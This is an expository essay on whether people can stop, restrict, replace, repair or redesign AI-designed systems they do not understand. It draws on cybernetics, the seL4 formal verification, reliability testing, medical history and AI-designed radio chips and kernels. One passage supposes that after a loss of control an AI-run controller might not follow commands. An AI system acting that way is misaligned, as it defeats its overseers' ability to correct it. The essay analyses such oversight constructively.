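Fewer than one grid in a million has a description even 5% shorter than the full list of squares. By the same reasoning, fewer than one in $2^k$ designs of any given size can be shortened by more than $k$ bits.

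AI picks its designs for their performance, not at random, so the counting argument needn't be discouraging. Designs that perform well are also a tiny minority, and we can't tell by counting whether they are among the few with short descriptions. For example, an engineer needs about 200 bits to describe a grid whose left half mirrors its right half. Only one grid in $2^{200}$ has that symmetry, but a search might well find one if the task itself is symmetrical.

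A short description is also different from an understanding. Suppose that the grid's performance depends almost entirely on 30 of its 400 squares. An engineer who knew this could explain how the grid works, even if the full pattern had no short description. Conversely, "run this search program with these settings" might be a short description of a huge design. Following it would reproduce every detail without helping anyone see why the design works.

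### Systems made of nearly separable parts

In his 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon gave a reason to expect that complex systems will often come in manageable pieces. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches each have 1,000 parts. One has to assemble a whole watch in one go, and if the telephone interrupts him, the unfinished watch falls apart. The other makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. If he is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on.

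If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either man adds a piece, the first adds a piece about 2.3 million times on average for every watch he finishes, and the second about 1,200 times. Simon concluded that complex systems that arise step by step and last will tend to consist of smaller, stable systems.

Herbert Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" if the parts within each unit affect one another strongly but the units affect one another only weakly. A person with a limited memory and a notebook can come to understand such a system by studying one unit for a while as though the rest were not changing, and later studying how the units affect one another overall.

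How far Simon's argument applies to AI-made designs depends on how they are made. A factory makes a chip's whole metal pattern from a finished plan, so no half-built version has to be stable. If the search program scores only the performance of the complete pattern, the scoring doesn't favour separable parts. The argument fits large software better, because someone has to keep changing it. If every change to one part broke ten others, an AI would struggle too. But if an AI can keep track of more interactions than a person can, it might be able to work with a more tangled program than any human team would tolerate.

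Simon saw that his evidence might be biased. If there are important complex systems without this structure, he wrote, they may largely escape our observation and understanding. Perhaps complex systems seem to come in neat parts because the ones that do are the ones people have managed to study.

### Studying technology as naturalists study organisms

Samuel Arbesman, a complexity scientist, takes a middle position in his 2016 book *Overcomplicated*. He thinks many technologies, including ones that people designed, are already too tangled for anyone to understand completely, but that people should still study them as naturalists study animals, a piece at a time and without expecting a complete theory. Just as naturalists collect and compare specimens, engineers can collect a system's odd failures, change one thing at a time, and record what happens.

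Of the four abilities in the first section, this method seems to help most with predicting what a system will do in familiar conditions, and it should help with many repairs. It helps less with redesigning the system or predicting what it will do in conditions nobody has observed. Similarly, doctors can treat many diseases but couldn't design a liver.

Programs designed by AI are harder to study than beetles in one way, because they can change much faster. A good description of a species is still useful a century later, while an AI may replace a program next week. Naturalists have also been at work for centuries. But engineers can copy a program, run it a thousand times under controlled conditions and inspect any part of it, which no naturalist can do with a beetle. Experiments in which people learn from machines give some idea of how much this helps.

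### Attainable in principle, by a community, and in time

Much of this disagreement comes from different uses of the word "can". An understanding is attainable in principle if some person could reach it with unlimited time and tools. It is attainable by a community if real people would reach it by dividing the work and using tools they have or could build. It is attainable in time if they would also reach it soon enough, in either sense that premise 4 allows.

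Deutsch's argument is about what people can understand in principle. I find it fairly persuasive for chips and programs, since they consist of familiar elements, but it leaves open whether there is an explanation that one person could hold in mind. The evidence from Boudry and his co-authors is about communities and comes from natural science, where thousands of people had decades or centuries to work on the same unchanging questions. Humphreys doubts that even a community can follow certain computations in practice. None of these writers shows how long it would take to understand a particular AI-made design.

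To retake control of a system, people have to understand it in time. Suppose that fifty engineers could work out an AI-written grid controller in six years. A group could then understand it in principle, but six years would be far too late if the hospitals had fuel for a week and no other controller could run the grid. It might be soon enough if an old, wasteful controller could keep the lights on in the meantime.

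## The view that control does not require understanding

People who reject premise 3 argue that many systems are like the grid with its old controller, and that operators can retake control without understanding the system if they know some simpler things. What they need to know depends on which of the five acts they attempt.

| Act | What people must know | What they can do without |
|---|---|---|
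| Stop | How to cut the system off, and what will happen once it is off | How the system works |
| Restrict | What the system could still do within the limits | Why it chooses one action over another |
| Replace | What the job requires, including anything that other systems have come to rely on | How the old design did the job |
| Repair | Which part causes the fault, and what else depends on that part | The reasons for parts that have nothing to do with the fault |
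| Redesign | How the parts together produce the behaviour, and how a change would alter it | Very little |

People often avoid a harder act of control by using an easier one, such as replacing a part instead of repairing it. A garage that finds a fault in a car's electronic control unit will usually fit a new unit, and the mechanic never learns what went wrong inside the old one. This repairs the car because someone else makes spare units and the connections are standard.

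A system is harder to replace if other things have come to depend on behaviour that nobody wrote down. For example, the AI-written grid program might happen to switch loads in a pattern that keeps an old transformer cool. A new program could meet every written requirement and still burn out the transformer.

Even stopping a system may take more knowledge than the table suggests. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that whoever decides whether to turn off an AI needs to understand its risks and benefits. They also warn that AI-generated safety documents can look coherent even when no person understands the argument in them. They want decision-makers to show they can explain, question and revise that argument, and to list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

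This is a good objection to the idea that an off switch is enough. But Barrett and colleagues mostly want people to understand the decision, the setting and the argument for safety. A grid operator could know all three and still admit on the list that nobody can explain the program's code.

### How many responses a controller needs

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, was one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* he worked out how many different responses a controller needs. He called the result the law of requisite variety.

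Ashby described control as a game. A disturbance occurs, the controller sees it and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome. The controller wants as few different outcomes as possible, ideally just one. Here is a table with eight disturbances, two responses and outcomes labelled with letters:

| Disturbance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
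| Response B | e | f | g | h | a | b | c | d |

The controller's best plan is to choose A for disturbances 1 to 4 and B for 5 to 8, which leaves four outcomes: a, b, c and d. No other plan leaves fewer. Each letter appears only once in each row, so each response can produce a given outcome for only one disturbance. With two responses, one outcome can cover at most two disturbances, and eight disturbances need at least

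$$\frac{8}{2} = 4 \text{ outcomes.}$$

The same limit applies to any table in which no response gives the same outcome twice. If we measure variety in bits (the logarithm to base 2), division becomes subtraction, and the law is

$$V_{\text{outcomes}} \ge V_{\text{disturbances}} - V_{\text{responses}}.$$

In the example, that is 3 − 1 = 2 bits, or four outcomes. The controller would need eight responses to hold the outcome constant.

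The controller has to recognise each disturbance and know which response goes with it. A printed list would be enough, even if it didn't explain why the responses work. In this respect the law supports the view of people who reject premise 3.

But the law also implies that understanding a system isn't enough to control it. Ashby applied the law to dictators and concluded that Hitler's power to regulate Germany was only that of one man. Similarly, if an AI program has been making thousands of different adjustments to a grid, a few operators with a few switches can't keep the supply as steady, even if they understand the program perfectly. They would need other machines to provide the missing responses.

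Operators can manage with fewer responses if something absorbs part of the disturbance. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* points out that a bacterium has only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement, yet copes with a complicated environment. On a grid, large batteries can absorb many small surges. If the batteries made the disturbances in the example indistinguishable in pairs, the minimum number of outcomes would fall from four to 8/(2 × 2) = 2.

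### Whether a good regulator must be a model

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) seems, from its title, to prove premise 3. If whatever controls a system well must be a model of it, then people who want to control an AI-designed system would apparently need a model of it too.

The theorem concerns a regulator that responds to the state of a system, where the state and the response together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby measure success by entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the outcomes are, which is zero if the outcome is always the same. An optimal regulator makes the entropy as low as it can be. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state, so that there is a function

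$$h : S \to R$$

from the system's states $S$ to the regulator's responses $R$. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes gives one response to a state and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes.
2. Make the regulator choose more often whichever response leads to the more common outcome. The outcomes become more predictable, so the entropy falls.
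3. But the entropy was already as low as possible, which is a contradiction. So all the responses that an optimal regulator gives to one state must lead to the same outcome.
4. The regulator can therefore keep one response for each state and drop the rest without doing any worse.

Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model because its actions are the system's states "seen through a mapping". A thermostat meets this definition. It turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm. If no other rule for switching the heating on and off keeps the temperature steadier, the thermostat is a simplest optimal regulator. Its function $h$ maps "cold" to "on" and "warm" to "off", and the theorem requires no other modelling. Conant and Ashby explicitly include regulators that, like a thermostat, wait for an error before correcting it.

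Other writers have found that the title overstates the result. Wentworth (2021) writes in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the claim is "simply false" if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables and structure from information about them. Thobani (2024) argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that the definition is permissive enough to cover systems that don't use an internal model.

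In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a version of the theorem that defines a model differently. They show that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them as information comes in. But the observer supplies this interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial. So none of these results implies that a person must be able to explain a system to control it.

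The regulator can also be a machine. Ashby showed that if a machine perfectly holds an outcome at whatever target a person sets, that person has complete control of the outcome. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees controls the temperature of the room without knowing how the thermostat works. The same could be true of an AI-written grid program with a dial for voltage.

This view holds only if the machine follows commands. After a loss of control, people can't assume that it will, and they would need some way to check.

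### Proving that a program does what people asked

Formal verification offers such a check for some software. The best-known case is seL4, an operating-system kernel. (This kind of kernel is the core of an operating system, the part with unlimited access to the hardware, so an error in it can undermine everything else on the machine.) Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe how they proved that the kernel's program does what its specification requires. Roughly, they did the following:

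1. They wrote a specification of what the kernel must do when a program makes a request or the hardware interrupts it, without saying how.
2. They wrote a detailed working prototype, and then wrote the kernel itself by hand in the programming language C.
3. They translated all of these into the language of a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a logical argument.
4. They proved that the detailed design does only what the specification allows, and that the C program does only what the detailed design allows.
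5. The theorem prover checked the proof.

The fourth step matches states of the program to states of the specification. Suppose a program state $s$ corresponds to a specification state $\sigma$. The team had to show that whenever the program can move from $s$ to a state $s'$, the specification can move from $\sigma$ to a state $\sigma'$ that corresponds to $s'$. If this holds for every possible move, the program will always match the specification, however long it runs, and no one has to try every sequence of moves.

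To prove it, the team needed more than 150 facts about the kernel that remain true whatever it does, such as that a certain kind of reference always points to an object of the right type. Establishing such facts took 80% of the effort in the first stage of the proof.

The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that maintains seL4, the original proof covered about 7,500 lines of the C. The proof is 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including nine spent on tools and other general groundwork. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Klein and his co-authors thought they could do the same proof work for another kernel in about six person-years.

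Student projects and work to port the program to other hardware had revealed 16 defects before the C verification began in earnest. The verification revealed another 144.

This method could help people who want to retake control, because they wouldn't have to trust the programmer. A small, simple program can check the finished proof, so nobody has to read its 200,000 lines or follow the reasoning behind the code. If an AI produced both a grid program and a proof, people could in principle accept the program without understanding its design. AI already writes some machine-checked proofs in mathematics, so the labour of writing proofs may become much cheaper.

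People would still have to understand the specification. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic might say they had shown only that the program has "precisely the same bugs that the specification contains". They reply that the specification is far easier to think about. It is a third the length of the C program when both are written in the same notation, and it uses simpler concepts.

A specification for a power grid would be harder to get right. Suppose engineers require only that the grid's frequency never fall below 49.5 hertz. The frequency drops when demand exceeds supply, and a program can raise it by disconnecting customers. A program that blacked out half a city in every cold snap could therefore be proven to meet the requirement.

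People must understand the assumptions too. In 2009 the seL4 team assumed that the hardware worked, that the compiler (which turns C into machine instructions) made no mistakes, and that the assembly code and start-up code were correct. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later removed the compiler assumption by proving that the machine instructions match the C. A proof about a grid program would also assume that the engineers had described the grid correctly, including how its old transformers behave.

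The seL4 kernel is also a favourable case, because the people who verified it could work with the people who designed it. They kept the design simple where they could, and limited the points at which one task could interrupt another. During the first stage of the proof, they made about 500 changes to the specification and the detailed design. Roughly half fixed bugs, and the rest made the proof easier. So seL4 doesn't show that anyone could verify a complicated program that no one understood. An AI might be able to search for programs that are easy to verify, but someone would have to ask it to.

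The kernel's history gives some idea of how much work it takes to change a verified program. Adding one self-contained feature took a day to design and write, and less than a week to verify. Another change altered how the kernel handles permission to reply to a message, and the team had relied on the old behaviour throughout the proof. That change affected less than 5% of the code, but verifying it took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. People who took over a program with a proof could make small repairs and check at once that they had broken nothing. If they wanted to redesign it, they could use the proof to detect failures, but they would have to work out for themselves what to try next.

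### What a clean record can establish

Many systems have no specification precise enough for a proof. People can still test them without knowing anything about the design.

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ each time someone uses it, independently of the other times. The probability that it passes $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance, set

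$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) \approx -3$, and for small $p$, $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$. So

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. For 3,000 trials, that bound is about one in a thousand.

This is enough for many purposes. If a thousand copies of a controller each ran for a year without failing, they would have run for 8.76 million hours in total. By the same calculation, the failure rate would be below about one per 2.9 million hours, or on average less than one failure per controller every 330 years.

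Such testing is not nearly enough for aircraft and nuclear reactors. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, between failures. If engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would wait 114 years on average to see one failure. By the formula above, they would need about 340 years without a failure to be 95% confident that the system met the requirement.

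Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined what happens if engineers fix each bug they find and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as the experimenters removed bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the one-in-a-billion target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

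Another common idea is to have several teams write separate versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. This helps greatly if the versions fail independently, but Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates. The same doubt would apply to designs from several AI systems, particularly if the systems had been trained on similar data.

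Testing works better for systems that receive inputs rarely in use but can be tested quickly. By Butler and Finelli's figures, if a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testers would see a failure at the one-in-a-billion level after about 1.3 years on average. But flight software handles ten or more inputs a second, and a grid controller would be much closer to that rate than to one a day. Ashmore is somewhat more hopeful, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can put a useful figure on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

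All these figures apply only if people use the system under the same conditions as in the tests. Ordinary trials can also easily miss any behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

### Two remedies that nobody could explain

Doctors often use treatments they can't explain, so they have a lot of experience with the problem of changing conditions. Carter (2026) writes in *The Legibility Problem* that millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin for over 70 years and that scientists still do not fully understand how it works.

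Doctors nevertheless control its use well. They know what dose to give, and that it is dangerous for patients whose kidneys are failing. They can also take a patient off it and prescribe something else, so in the terms of the table, they can stop, restrict and replace it. They would have more trouble redesigning it, because a small change to the molecule can greatly alter its effects. Phenformin, a close chemical relative, also lowers blood sugar, but American regulators took it off the general market in the late 1970s because it too often caused a fatal build-up of acid in the blood.

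Metformin is a good example for people who reject premise 3, but it has advantages that a new AI-made design would lack. Carter points out that it came from a long series of experiments by people, starting with herbal medicine and followed by animal studies and clinical trials. The human body has also hardly changed since doctors began prescribing the drug, so a trial from decades ago is still evidence about patients today. A test of a grid program, however, may be out of date once engineers connect a new wind farm.

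The treatment of scurvy shows what can happen when the conditions do change. Scurvy, a disease caused by a lack of vitamin C, used to kill sailors on long voyages. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave pairs of sick sailors different treatments, and the pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered best. The Royal Navy began to issue lemon juice widely in the 1790s and had almost eliminated scurvy from its ships within a couple of decades.

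Nobody knew that the juice worked because of a vitamin, and many people thought it worked because of the acid. In the 1860s the navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes, which were at least as sour and grew in British colonies. The limes contained much less vitamin C, and suppliers destroyed much of it by exposing the juice to air and passing it through copper pipes.

For some time the mistake did little harm, because steamships had shortened voyages and most sailors reached fresh food before they could fall ill. Then scurvy broke out badly on a British Arctic expedition in 1875–76, even though the crews received lime juice. Some doctors concluded that citrus juice had never been a reliable cure, and many came to blame tainted meat. Explorers were still dying of scurvy in the early twentieth century, more than 150 years after Lind's experiment.

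The navy had used lemons successfully for decades, but that record didn't cover limes. Nobody knew which property of the juice had to stay the same, so nobody could tell that switching to limes was dangerous, or what to fix when the remedy failed.

However, doctors could have avoided the mistake without a full explanation. In 1907 two Norwegian researchers, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, found that they could give guinea pigs scurvy by restricting their diet. Other researchers then fed guinea pigs different foods and compared how well each food prevented the disease. By the end of the First World War they had shown that lime juice was much weaker than lemon juice, more than a decade before anyone identified vitamin C. A naval doctor in the 1860s could have compared the two juices with a few guinea pigs before the fleet depended on lime juice.

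A good test can therefore partly replace an explanation, provided that people repeat it whenever something changes. Holst and Frølich were lucky in their choice of animal, because rats and most other mammals make their own vitamin C and don't get scurvy. The people responsible for an AI-made design would need similar luck, or enough understanding to choose the right test.

### Going back to an older design

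Lemons still grew around the Mediterranean, and the navy could have gone back to them at little cost, but first it would have had to realise that the limes were the problem.

Where an older design survives and people understand it, going back to it is often the easiest way to retake control. Companies that use AI-written kernels (small programs that run one heavy calculation on a chip) could return to human-written ones without understanding the AI's versions, though they would lose some performance.

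The older design has to be kept in working order, though, which takes people who make the spare parts and know how to run it, as well as a set of plans. Restarting production of the F-1 engine would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, even though its records were good.

People may also have come to depend on things the older design could never do. Suppose a grid controller from 2015 managed 50 power stations. An AI-written program replaces it and handles fluctuations so well that the grid company connects two million solar roofs and home batteries and closes 20 of the stations. The old controller still works, and engineers understand every line of it. But it can't direct the batteries, and some of the stations it relied on are gone, so by Ashby's law it has too few responses for the new disturbances.

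Going back might then mean supplying, say, 70% of the electricity that people now use. That could be tolerable for a few months if hospitals, water pumps and food stores were supplied first. It would be much worse if factories, heating and transport had switched to electricity and needed the remaining 30%. Going back would then be harder because society had changed, even though the controller was no harder to understand than it was in 2015.

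The grid company could find out how dependent it had become on the new controller by running the old one for a day each year. If the exercise went badly, the company could keep a few more power stations open or reprogram the old controller to manage some of the batteries. These precautions would cost money every year, and the company would see no benefit until something went wrong.

Some AI-made designs will have no predecessor. If AI invented the first effective treatment for a disease, doctors who lost confidence in it would have no earlier effective treatment to go back to. They could keep using it while researchers looked for another, and the researchers might succeed without learning how the first one worked. But the researchers would need to understand the disease well enough to find a treatment themselves, which nobody had managed before.

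## What is not understood in AI-designed chips and infrastructure

The grid program in the earlier sections is imaginary, but AI-designed chips exist, and engineers have measured them. Someone who says that nobody understands such a chip could mean that nobody knows:

- the physics, meaning the laws its parts obey;
- the specification, meaning what it is supposed to do;
- the structure, meaning which parts it has and how they connect;
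- the reason for the structure, meaning why this arrangement does the job when most others don't.

For the radio chips that people most often call incomprehensible, only the reason is missing, and engineers have begun to find parts of it.

### How a program designs a radio chip

Radio chips send and receive the signals in phones, car radars and satellite links. Besides transistors, they contain flat metal shapes that split, combine and filter the signal. At high frequencies, a small change to a shape can greatly alter its effect on the signal. Engineers usually start from a few textbook shapes and adjust their dimensions.

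Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University starts from the performance it wants. In December 2024 it published a paper in *Nature Communications* about AI that creates the metal shapes and the circuits around them from a list of requirements. This approach is called inverse design. Zhou, Bannister and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization using Electro-Optical Electric-Field Measurements*, used the same kind of method on a simpler part, a filter that passes low frequencies and blocks high ones. They worked as follows:

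1. They divided a small square of circuit board into 13 rows of 13 pixels, each either metal or bare.
2. They generated 100,000 random patterns and simulated how each would respond to a signal. Rotated and mirrored copies brought the total to 400,000.
3. They trained a neural network on these examples to predict the response directly from the pattern. The response is a list of 114 numbers, which describe how the pattern passes and reflects signals at 19 frequencies. The predictions were off by 3.2% on average.
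4. They ran a genetic algorithm, a kind of evolutionary search. It used the network to score candidate patterns and bred new candidates from the good ones until it found a pattern that met the target.
5. They built that pattern and measured it.

The finished filter passed at least 92% of the signal's power at frequencies up to 7 gigahertz and less than 1% above 9.5 gigahertz, very close to the simulated results.

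The neural network saves time because simulating every candidate would be slow. According to *Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* (2026), a network of this kind makes a prediction in less than a millisecond. Even at a thousand predictions a second, trying all $2^{169}$ patterns (about $7.5 \times 10^{50}$) would take more than $10^{40}$ years.

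Sengupta's group has both simulated and measured amplifiers. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023), an earlier paper from the group, describes one that works from 30 to 94 gigahertz. Across that range, its maximum output power varies from 47 to 89 milliwatts and its efficiency from 16% to 24.7%.

### What Sengupta said humans cannot understand

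Wireless Design Online's *AI Slashes Cost And Time For Chip Design* (2025) reprints Princeton's announcement of the *Nature Communications* paper. In it, Sengupta says of the new structures, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." He adds that a chip has more possible configurations than the universe has atoms, and that no person could understand that level of complexity.

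The number of possible configurations is a weak reason to think a particular chip is incomprehensible, because an engineer only has to understand one of them. Similarly, people can read a novel even though there are far more possible novels than atoms in the universe.

A design can also be surprising without being hard to understand. In Live Science's *'Beyond human intuition'*, Toby Bi of the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light says that, for tiny parts that steer light on a chip, inverse design often finds a structure "no human would have drawn". His remark is about whether a person would have thought of the design, and people often understand ideas they would never have had.

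The radio chips obey ordinary electromagnetism, which engineers can simulate. People wrote the specification, and the design file records every tile. Engineers can therefore predict a chip's behaviour and make more copies without knowing why the pattern works, but they have more trouble when a chip fails.

Sengupta says that the AI can produce faulty arrangements, including elements that don't work, and that there are "pitfalls that still require human designers to correct". A simulation can show that a pattern misses its target, but not which tiles cause the error.

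### Looking for the reason

Zhou and Sengupta (2026) write in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* that how these structures work "has received little study". So part of the ignorance may exist only because few people have studied them.

Zhou, Bannister and their colleagues moved a small, mostly glass probe across their filter in half-pixel steps and mapped the electric field above it. At the frequencies the filter passes, they found a continuous path for the signal from input to output, with some of the pixels along it touching only at their corners. A one-pixel gap surrounded the path. They think the gap and the loose pixels beyond it may slow the wave. Near the frequency where the filter starts to block, the field formed standing waves, rather like those in a conventional filter made of neighbouring metal lines.

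That is a partial explanation in terms engineers already use, though the researchers hedge it with words like "likely" and "somewhat". They could have tested it better by removing the loose pixels and checking whether the filter changed as their account implies, but they didn't.

Zhou and Sengupta tried a different approach. They gave the large language model Claude Opus 5.5 the tile patterns as plain text, without a calculator or any other tool, and asked it to describe each one as an equivalent circuit. An equivalent circuit replaces an odd piece of metal with familiar components, such as coils and capacitors, that would behave in the same way. The model also had to predict each pattern's impedance $Z$, which determines how much of a signal bounces back. Engineers often express this as

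$$\Gamma = \frac{Z - 50}{Z + 50},$$

where 50 ohms is the usual standard and the size of $\Gamma$ is the fraction of the wave's amplitude that is reflected.

The model correctly identified which pieces of metal were connected in all 22 patterns, except that it missed one isolated tile. On eight designs from the genetic algorithm, its predictions of $\Gamma$ were off by 0.30 on average, compared with 0.76 for guessing 50 ohms every time. It tended to place features of the response about 16% too low in frequency. When asked what frequency a design was for, it was right to within 15% for all three 80-gigahertz designs and wrong for all five 40-gigahertz designs.

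The repairs are better evidence of understanding. Zhou and Sengupta chose seven designs that had missed their specifications and let the model change at most twelve of the 324 tiles in each, with five simulations to check its attempts. The model improved all seven and brought five within specification. In one design, it identified a large metal plate that was connected only to ground. By changing two tiles, it disconnected the plate from ground and connected it to the signal path. It predicted that the loss would fall from 0.80 decibels to 0.42, and the simulation gave 0.46.

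These results come from simulations, with one run per design, and nobody compared the model with a simple search that had the same budget. But luck probably doesn't explain them all. The first edit improved every design, before the model had received any feedback on its own changes. If a random edit were as likely to help as to harm, the chance of all seven helping would be 1 in 128. A genetic algorithm that could try thousands of small changes might also repair the designs, but without identifying what had been wrong.

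The explanation came from an AI, but an engineer can see from the pattern that the plate touches only ground, and can check the circuit by hand. Engineers could also collect such explanations while they still control the AI and keep them with the design files.

The evidence so far covers small, flat patterns. A researcher at the University of Southern California now uses several of a chip's metal layers, while the earlier Princeton work used one (USC Viterbi, *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*, 2026). A probe above the chip would probably reveal much less about the lower layers, and an equivalent circuit would have to include the effects between layers.

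Sengupta's group has extended its own method. Its 2025 conference paper on amplifiers between 30 and 120 gigahertz, cited in *Multi-Solution Inverse Design of Pixelated Patch Antennas Using an Autoregressive Transformer* (2026), describes "end-to-end synthesis" of radio chips. Princeton University announced in *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) that Sengupta would direct a $10 million government and industry project to automate more of the work. According to Electronics For You's *AI Finds RF Chip Designs That Humans Miss*, engineers can now ask the group's software for layouts that look more traditional and are easier to debug.

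People could retake control of any one of these chips without much difficulty. The metal doesn't change after manufacture, and the owner of a phone can switch it off. A manufacturer that no longer trusted a strange amplifier could go back to conventional ones, though it might need several to cover the same range of frequencies.

### Processors and OpenAI's Jalapeño

AI-designed processors have so far been more conventional. Kundu's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* describes a simple processor that the startup Verkor.io says its AI agent designed in 12 hours from a 219-word specification. The design passes each instruction through five stages, and an engineer familiar with other processors could probably understand it. The company has simulated the processor but not manufactured it.

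The specification is the layer to worry about here because it is 219 words long and leaves most of the decisions to the AI. A published standard fixes what each instruction must do, and the company checked the processor against a reference simulator. But the standard sets no requirements for speed or power use, so someone has to notice if the AI has made a bad choice about either.

For larger chips, people still make most of the important choices. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* reports that engineers still define the architecture and decide what a chip does and how, although the company Architect Labs claimed in August 2026 that AI had developed one of its chips almost entirely. In Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*, the Berkeley researcher Sagar Karandikar describes an AI system that found a rule for deciding what a processor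 keeps in its fast memory. The rule beat the previous best by 5.3% on one set of tests, but he says there was "still a lot of human guidance".

People and AI both contributed to the design of Jalapeño, OpenAI's chip for running large language models. OpenAI (2026) announced it in June with the chipmaker Broadcom and said that AI had accelerated "parts of the design and optimization process". OpenAI's engineers worked out how to divide the chip's memory and processing, and Broadcom turned the design into silicon. AI helped the engineers compare ways of building parts of the chip and shortened the cycles of design and checking.

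AI also improved the chip's arithmetic circuits. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that this made one kind of circuit 8% smaller and another 10% smaller. Perhaps nobody knows why the smaller circuits are laid out exactly as they are. But an arithmetic circuit has an unusually clear specification, since everyone agrees on what the product of two numbers should be, and engineers can often prove that a circuit meets it. If they stopped trusting one of these circuits, they could use the larger one in the next version of the chip.

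### The code that runs on Jalapeño

The kernels, the small programs that run on the chip, are stranger than the chip itself. In a large language model, they carry out steps such as attention, which relates each word to the words before it. Engineers have long written kernels by hand because a badly arranged one leaves much of the chip idle while data is fetched.

For Jalapeño, OpenAI increasingly leaves this work to Codex, its AI programming agent. Shan and colleagues say that people were closely involved at first, but that a more powerful internal version of Codex later took over more of it. Some kernels are about 3,000 lines long. OpenAI checks them for correctness and uses a sanitizer, which looks for certain kinds of error while a program runs.

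The physics and the specification are understood here too. Researchers have published the mathematics of attention, and a simple, slow program can carry it out in a few lines. Most of the other lines in a kernel are there for speed, and control which data to fetch, when, and which part of the chip should use it. Jalapeño depends heavily on fetching data before it is needed, which Shan and his co-authors call "more difficult to reason about". They expect Codex to find good arrangements by trying them and studying detailed records of what the chip did. An engineer could then know what a kernel computes and how fast it is without knowing why its order of fetches is faster than the others.

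A timing mistake may only make the kernel slower. A worse mistake is for one part of the chip to read a number before another has finished writing it, because the answer may then be wrong only rarely. By the rule of three from the previous section, a million runs without an error show only that such errors occur less than about three times in a million. That may be good enough for a chatbot, but it would be less reassuring if the same chip helped to run a power grid.

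OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI-written code for selected parts of one of the company's models ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as the existing code by human experts. If OpenAI went back to the human code, those parts would run at 56% to 67% of their speed with the AI-written code.

The whole model would slow down less. If the selected parts take up a fraction $f$ of the running time with the AI's code, and that code is $s$ times as fast as the human code, going back multiplies the total time by

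$$1 + f(s - 1).$$

OpenAI doesn't report the value of $f$. If $f$ were one half, the model would take 1.25 to 1.4 times as long, so the company would need 25% to 40% more chips to do the same work, which would be expensive but not catastrophic.

Some kernels, though, have no human-written version to go back to. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI had no kernel of its own for the form of attention used by DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model, until it tested that model on Jalapeño. Codex then wrote one without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers.

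They could probably do so, since they have written similar kernels and know what this one must compute. In the meantime, OpenAI could run the model on chips from Nvidia and other suppliers, which it says it will keep using. This works only while enough of those chips are available and people still know how to program them.

### Is Codex like a compiler?

Programmers rarely read the machine instructions that a compiler produces from their code, and few people think programmers have lost control of their programs as a result. Someone could argue that engineers have no more reason to read 3,000 lines written by Codex than to read compiler output.

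The comparison partly holds, because in both cases people can understand what they asked for without understanding the faster version they get. If engineers keep a simple, slower program that does the same calculation as the kernel, they can compare the two sets of answers. They can also change the simple program and have the AI write a new kernel, without editing the old one.

People wrote the rules that an ordinary compiler follows, so an engineer who finds a wrong instruction in its output can trace it to a rule. Correcting that rule prevents the same error in every program it would have affected. If Codex makes a mistake in a kernel, engineers can correct the kernel or ask for another, but they can't find a line in Codex that caused the mistake.

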